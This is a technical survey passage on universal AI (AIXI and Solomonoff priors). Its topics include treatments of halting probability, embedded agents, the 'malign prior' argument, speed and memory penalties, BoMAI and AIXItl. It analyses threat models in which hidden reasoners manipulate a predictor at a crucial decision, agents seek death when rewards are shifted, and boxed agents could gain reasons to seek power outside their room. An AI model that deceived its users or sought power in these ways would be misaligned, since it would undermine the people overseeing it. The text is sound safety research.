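Cole Wyeth and Hutter give a simple example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Action 1 pays 1 unit. Action 2 pays 2 units, but half the time the environment stops before paying. Rewards at step $t$ count for $2^{-t}$, so an agent that always takes action 1 gets a total of 1. An agent that always takes action 2 is still receiving percepts at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. If it gets nothing after the environment stops, its value is

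$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac23.$$

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. It proves that, for an agent maximising expected reward, this is equivalent to a chance of entering a state where the reward is zero forever.

If the program has merely failed to predict, Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of assigning that probability to possible futures, and values each policy by its worst case. In the example, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst future gives a reward of 1 on every remaining step. This adds $\sum_t(1-2^{-t})2^{-t}=2/3$ to the value of action 2.

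A third option is to rescale the remaining probabilities, which ignores the programs that have stopped:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaled to nothing missing | 1 | 2 |

An agent that avoids death takes action 1, and the other two agents take action 2. If a reward of zero were possible, the worst case would be zero reward forever, and the first two treatments would agree. Wyeth and Hutter prove that these two treatments agree whenever rewards are non-negative and can be zero.

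The difference is greatest when rewards are negative. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 0 and the agent receives −0.5 per step while alive. If death is worth 0, the agent does better by dying. The 2016 paper proves that an agent that knows its environment will seek death when its rewards are shifted to this range, although it would avoid death with rewards from 0 to 1. The worst-case treatment assigns the missing cases −1 per step, so the agent avoids them. Adding a constant to every reward would not change the agent's behavior in an environment that never stops.

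Hutter's original formula for agents with an infinite future omits rewards in histories that end, which leads to another strange choice. In an example from Leike and Hutter's paper on AIXI's computability, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward once and then the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent using the original formula chooses the tiny reward.

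Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs stop when agents die, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Choosing between these treatments is therefore another assumption, besides the choice of machine. This choice can even create a dogma. If most of the weight belongs to programs that stop as soon as the agent deviates from $\pi$, an agent that interprets stopping as death will follow $\pi$, just as it would for fear of hell. Rescaling removes this dogma because the programs that stopped no longer count, but it would also make the agent ignore a program that stopped because of a real danger.

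### Agents inside the universe they predict

AIXI's prior assigns no probabilities to the agent's own actions, so AIXI never treats its choice as evidence about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) instead defines the prior over *universes*, which are hypotheses about the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

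A prior over percepts given actions is not fully interchangeable with a prior over the combined sequence of actions and percepts. Any hypothesis of the first kind can be written as a semimeasure over the combined sequence, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that this does not seem to hold if a program must be able to approximate both forms from below. A prior that covers every combined-sequence semimeasure that can be approximated this way may therefore leave out some environments that AIXI considers.

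When the agent is part of the universe being modelled, one piece of code can describe several agents, which shortens some programs. Suppose the agent takes 100 bits to describe and a different agent it meets takes another 100. If the second agent is instead a copy, the program needs only the first 100 bits and perhaps 10 more to run them twice. Before any data arrive, the prior therefore gives the copy $2^{90}$ times the weight of that particular different agent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. A penalty on running time would not remove this preference for the copy, since both agents have to run in either case. A change of machine could, though a lead of 90 bits is harder to overcome than A's lead of four.

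This affects what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two agents get 3 units each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With AIXI's kind of prior, the other agent's move doesn't depend on this one's, and defecting always pays more. An embedded agent instead asks what it should expect given that it cooperates. Let $p$ be the probability that the other agent is a copy that makes the same choice, and suppose that a stranger cooperates half the time. Then

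$$\text{cooperate: }3p+1.5(1-p),\qquad \text{defect: }p+3(1-p).$$

Cooperating is better if $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. A prior over universes that makes copies likely enough can therefore lead the agent to cooperate. Philosophers call this way of choosing *evidential decision theory*, and they disagree about whether it is rational. Under its rival, *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its action causes, so it defects even against an exact copy.

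Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions converge to the truth if the true universe has a positive weight in the prior. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents that use the same kind of prior, so the paper constructs a special universal predictor to meet it. But the predictions converge only for what the agent sees while following its own policy. In general, the agents approach what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. An agent that pulls the left lever forever because it believes in hell satisfies that definition.

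Treating actions as evidence can even make an untried lever look worse. Suppose an embedded agent assigns 90% probability to a universe in which the right lever gives a reward of 0.9 per step, but agents like it pull that lever only once in a million times. It assigns the other 10% to a universe in which the lever ends all rewards, and such agents pull it once in a hundred times. AIXI would expect $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ per step from the right lever and pull it. The embedded agent treats pulling the lever as evidence about which universe it is in, which raises the probability of the second universe to about 99.9%. It therefore expects less than 0.001 per step from the right lever and stays with the left one, which gives 0.3.

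## Hypotheses that contain other reasoners, and limits on time and memory

A program that describes a universe can contain reasoners other than the agent and its copies. If their actions affect what the program prints, they can influence anyone who uses the program to make predictions. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that such programs might hold much of the weight in the universal prior. People who accept his argument call the prior *malign*. Weighting programs by $2^{-\text{length}}$ makes the problem possible, because running a whole universe for billions of years doesn't reduce a program's weight.

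### How a short program could contain a manipulator

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) starts from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule based on their neighbours. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu guesses that an 8-by-8 starting pattern is enough for intelligent life to evolve eventually. A readout rule, such as "print the state of this cell every so many ticks", turns the world into a sequence of bits. Xu estimates the total length at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

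Reasoners who evolved there might discover that their physics is simple and conclude that their world has a high weight in other people's universal priors. They could simulate other universes and look for a sensor whose data someone will use to make an important decision. They could then write the sensor's data into the cells that a simple readout rule samples, which would make their world a successful hypothesis. When the decision arrives, they could change what they write to get the result they want.

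A program that simulates the reasoners' world needs no extra code to specify when to switch, as a program that copies the best hypothesis and later prints the opposite would, because the reasoners choose the moment themselves.

Their hypothesis could even be shorter than the ordinary one, which has to specify our universe's laws and then pick out one sensor from everything in the universe. The reasoners only care about sensors that feed important predictions, so they have far fewer to choose from. They would spread their efforts over many targets, and a target that gets a share of $2^{-k}$ costs them the equivalent of $k$ bits. In this illustrative sum, only the 128 comes from Xu, and the other numbers are invented:

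| Bits needed for | Ordinary hypothesis | Hypothesis with reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoners' world and readout rule | 0 | 128 |
| Their decision to try this (1 chance in 1,000) | 0 | 10 |
| The laws of our universe | 500 | 500 |
| The sensor and how to read it | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 738 |

With these numbers, the reasoners' hypothesis gets $2^{62}$ times the weight of the ordinary one. If their world took 1,000 bits to describe, the ordinary hypothesis would instead get $2^{810}$ times the weight of theirs.

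The result therefore depends on whether the reasoners save more bits in finding the sensor than it takes to describe their own world. Xu estimates that they could gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on reference machines that favour them, and another factor of 1,000 by concentrating on important decisions. Together these save only 30 to 40 bits, while even the simplest world in Xu's range takes 80 bits to describe. The argument needs a further saving, such as the one in the table's fourth row. Xu also compares the length of the description of the reasoners' world with the megabyte or more of data that an agent would have by then, but this doesn't help much, because the ordinary hypothesis may also be far shorter than the data.

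*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a version by Wei Dai in which the reasoners' universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state. The reasoners build a trillion replicas of our planet, each with hidden machines that can alter crucial events. If a program picks out a planet by its coordinates, a replica takes about as many bits to specify as the original, so the replicas together have far more weight. If the program instead picks out "replica number $n$", specifying $n$ takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion replicas.

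### Whether the reasoners could succeed

The reasoners can't see their program's output, because the machine writes to its output tape but never reads it. They would have to guess which cells the readout rule samples and whether a live cell appears as a 0 or a 1. Defenders of the argument reply that the reasoners can send signals through many possible channels at once, and that the ordinary hypothesis has a similar problem, since very few ways of reading bits from our universe give the output of one particular camera.

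Another difficulty is that a simple rule might start sampling at the beginning of time, long before life exists. Xu answers that ordinary hypotheses also have to start late, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions. Wyeth still counts this as an obstacle, because the particular late times the reasoners need may take many bits to specify.

It is also unclear how the reasoners would know which predictions matter. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, points out that reasoners inside a computable world can't simulate anyone who uses the exact universal prior, because it is uncomputable, so they can only simulate people who use practical substitutes. Someone who needs timely answers would choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and the reasoners' own world is a very slow program. The reasoners could therefore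 influence the exact prior but wouldn't know how to use that influence, and the substitutes they can study would give them little weight.

In reply, a commenter compares the reasoners to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government, so a manipulator doesn't always have to simulate its target. But nostalgebraist responds that a small error in an approximation can change the whole result, as when engineers ignore the thin layer of air around a wing. Nobody has worked out how accurate the reasoners' guesses would have to be.

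They might also not want to try, because simulating other universes takes resources they could use at home, and different groups may want opposite outcomes. Xu suggests that 100 equally influential groups could avoid cancelling each other out if each acted with 1% probability. Wyeth suspects that caring so much about influencing other universes may be a philosophical mistake.

The regret bound limits the damage only loosely. If the ordinary hypothesis predicts every bit correctly and takes 800 bits to specify, the learner can lose at most 800 bits in total. Each time manipulation leads it to give the correct bit a probability of 1/16, it loses 4 bits, so the bound allows 200 such mistakes, and one of them could come at the decision that matters. The bound also requires our universe to be computable, which it may not be if it contains someone who really uses the Solomonoff prior.

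Wyeth's post is the latest entry in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong list last edited in February 2026. He used to reject the argument that the prior is malign outright, because if the prior gives serious weight to a simulation, we should too. He now thinks the prior has a real flaw because it doesn't include the assumption that its data come from a sensor attached to a predictor. That fact is therefore unexpected under the prior and needs explaining, and a universe full of intelligent life could explain it.

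But he also argues that the threat should fade. A hypothesis about manipulation has to specify when the reasoners intervene, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. As these pass without incident, the agent should learn that nobody is interfering. This could take many years, because the length of the shortest description of a moment grows very slowly. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

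Others think the problem extends beyond this prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) holds that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. A reviewer writes below Xu's post that the threat applies to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and looks for hypotheses about its own observations. On that view, switching to a speed prior would not be enough to remove the threat.

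### What a penalty on running time changes

Dividing a program's weight by its running time makes it expensive to wait for life to evolve. But the ordinary hypothesis also computes a whole universe, including every galaxy that has no effect on the sensor. Suppose that three programs fit the data equally well. The lengths of the first two come from the earlier table, and the other numbers are again invented:

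| Program | Length | Steps | Weight $2^{-\ell}$ | Weight $2^{-\ell}/t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our whole universe | 800 bits | $2^{400}$ | $2^{-800}$ | $2^{-1200}$ |
| The universe with reasoners | 738 bits | $2^{450}$ | $2^{-738}$ | $2^{-1188}$ |
| A rough model of the sensor's surroundings | 1,100 bits | $2^{60}$ | $2^{-1100}$ | $2^{-1160}$ |

Here the speed penalty ranks the rough local model first, above the hypotheses that contain other reasoners. But it ranks the true account of our universe last, so it removes the correct hypothesis along with the dangerous ones.

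The penalty may not even remove the danger. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that a program can reason abstractly about what simulators would probably do, without running their universe. If such a program were 1,050 bits long and took $2^{70}$ steps, its weight would be $2^{-1120}$, far more than that of any program in the table. A commenter doubts this is possible, since the program would seem to need to simulate the aliens to know what they want it to print. Xu reports a related worry from Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher. A fast program might work by searching for a second program and running it. To save search time, it might accept a second program that is slower than necessary, and the wasted steps could leave room for manipulation.

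One could instead impose a hard limit. A commenter on Wyeth's post favours giving equal weight to all programs of a fixed length $N$ that finish within $T$ steps. The learner then keeps a regret bound relative to every short predictor that meets the limit. Another commenter objects that a program simulating our universe would almost certainly exceed the limit. The learner would have to rely on whatever efficient predictors it found, and one of these could have its own goals and predict well until a false prediction served them. The first commenter replies that most of science also relies on approximations instead of simulating the universe. That answers the objection about excluding our universe, but it doesn't rule out a predictor that predicts well at first and later misleads the learner.

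### A penalty on memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a prior that penalises memory to design an agent with no reason to seek power. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters its rewards. It tries to maximise only the current episode's reward, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door. Anything the agent causes outside the room happens too late to affect that reward.

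This works only if the agent understands its situation. Suppose that in one model the reward is the number the operator enters, and in another it is whatever the computer's memory contains later, after someone outside has had a chance to change it. Both models predict the same observations as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so the agent can't tell from its data which is right. But an agent that believes the second model has a reason to influence the outside world.

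The prior therefore has to decide between the two models. The second has to keep track of events outside as well as the room, so it should need more memory. For illustration, suppose that a prior multiplies a program's weight by $\beta<1$ for each kilobyte it uses. If the second model is 30 bits shorter but needs 100 kilobytes more, its odds against the first are

$$2^{30}\times\beta^{100}.$$

With $\beta=1/2$, this is $2^{-70}$. If the second model does need more memory, a small enough $\beta$ outweighs the saving in length, however large.

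The safety proof assumes, roughly, that any accurate model in which outside events affect the reward uses more memory than the true model. Given this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will probably come to believe and keep believing that outside events don't affect its reward. In a longer version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) test the assumption empirically and explain that their safety result requires a limit on memory rather than time.

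Penalising memory has an advantage over penalising time because a program can reuse memory, whereas its running time keeps growing. A time penalty of $1/t$ would only halve the weight of a model that always took twice as long, too little to overcome a 30-bit advantage. A much steeper penalty, such as $2^{-t}$, would overcome it, but would also keep reducing the weight of the true model the longer the agent ran. If the true model needs only a fixed amount of memory, a memory penalty reduces its weight only once, however steep the penalty is.

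BoMAI also leaves exploration to a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. The probability that the mentor acts is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn, capped at 1. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and this probability goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much per episode as the mentor would. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Including them makes the agent far too slow to run in practice.

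These results describe only the long run and don't establish when the agent will have settled on a safe model. They also assume that the room stays sealed and that the agent plans with its single most probable model. An agent that averaged over all its models, as AIXI does, would still give some weight to those in which gaining power outside the room increases reward.

### Limits on the agent's own thinking

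Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, AIXI*tl*, limits the agent's calculations without giving slow worlds less weight. It considers programs of at most $l$ bits that suggest an action in every cycle and estimate how much reward their policy will earn. Before it acts, it searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate this reward, as measured by the same universal prior that AIXI uses.

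In each cycle, AIXI*tl* runs all the approved programs for up to $t$ steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. Because no program can win by overestimating its reward, AIXI*tl* can guarantee at least as much reward under this prior as any approved program that stays within the time limit. With $l=100$ and $t=1{,}000$, a cycle could take about $10^{33}$ steps.

These limits apply to the programs that choose actions, whereas a speed prior penalises the programs that describe the world. Suppose A and B are environments again, and $t$ is 1,000. A takes 4,096 steps, but AIXI*tl* doesn't exclude it, because a decision program can take A into account without running it if there is a short enough proof of the rewards A would give. The odds still favour A, whereas $S_{Kt}$ would favour B.

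AIXI*tl* is therefore not a remedy for a malign prior, because its proofs refer to a standard that still gives full weight to slow universes full of reasoners. The agent may also be far too cautious. If a good policy's reward is hard to prove, the programs that follow it can guarantee only a low estimate, and the agent will choose a worse policy with an easier proof.

### An agent that expects a cheap future

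A speed prior makes an agent assign low probability to any future that takes a lot of computing. Under $S_{Kt}$, the chance that the machine runs for at least $t$ steps is $1/t$. Suppose the agent has lived for 1,000 cycles, every cycle takes the same number of steps, and only one environment program remains. If the agent treats the missing probability as its probability of death, it gives itself a $1{,}000/T$ chance of surviving to cycle $T$.

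This makes it impatient. Suppose the left lever pays 0.3 per cycle from now until cycle 1,000,000, while the right lever pays nothing until cycle 200,000 and then 0.9 per cycle. If the world keeps running, the left lever earns about 300,000 units and the right one 720,000. But the agent expects only

$$0.3\times 1{,}000\times\ln 1{,}000\approx 2{,}070$$

units from the left lever and $0.9\times 1{,}000\times\ln 5\approx 1{,}450$ from the right, so it pulls the left one. An agent with the Solomonoff prior and the same single program would pull the right lever.

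The agent also expects its environment to return made-up results for very long computations. Suppose the agent can switch on a huge computer in its environment. The world has taken $10^{12}$ steps so far, and actually computing the machine's answer would bring the total to $10^{20}$. A rival program is 20 bits longer but prints a made-up answer with almost no extra computation. Until the agent switches on the computer, the program that would compute the real answer is favoured by about a million to 1. For predicting the answer, the rival gains a factor of $10^8$ for its shorter running time and loses only a factor of $2^{20}$ for its extra length, so it is favoured by about 95 to 1.

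How the agent acts on this depends on what it does with the missing probability. If it rescales the probabilities, it may switch on the computer while expecting a false answer. If it can then check the answer and finds it correct, it rules out the rival program. If it instead treats the missing probability as death, it gives itself only about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing any answer, so it will leave the computer off and never find out that the world has the resources to run it.
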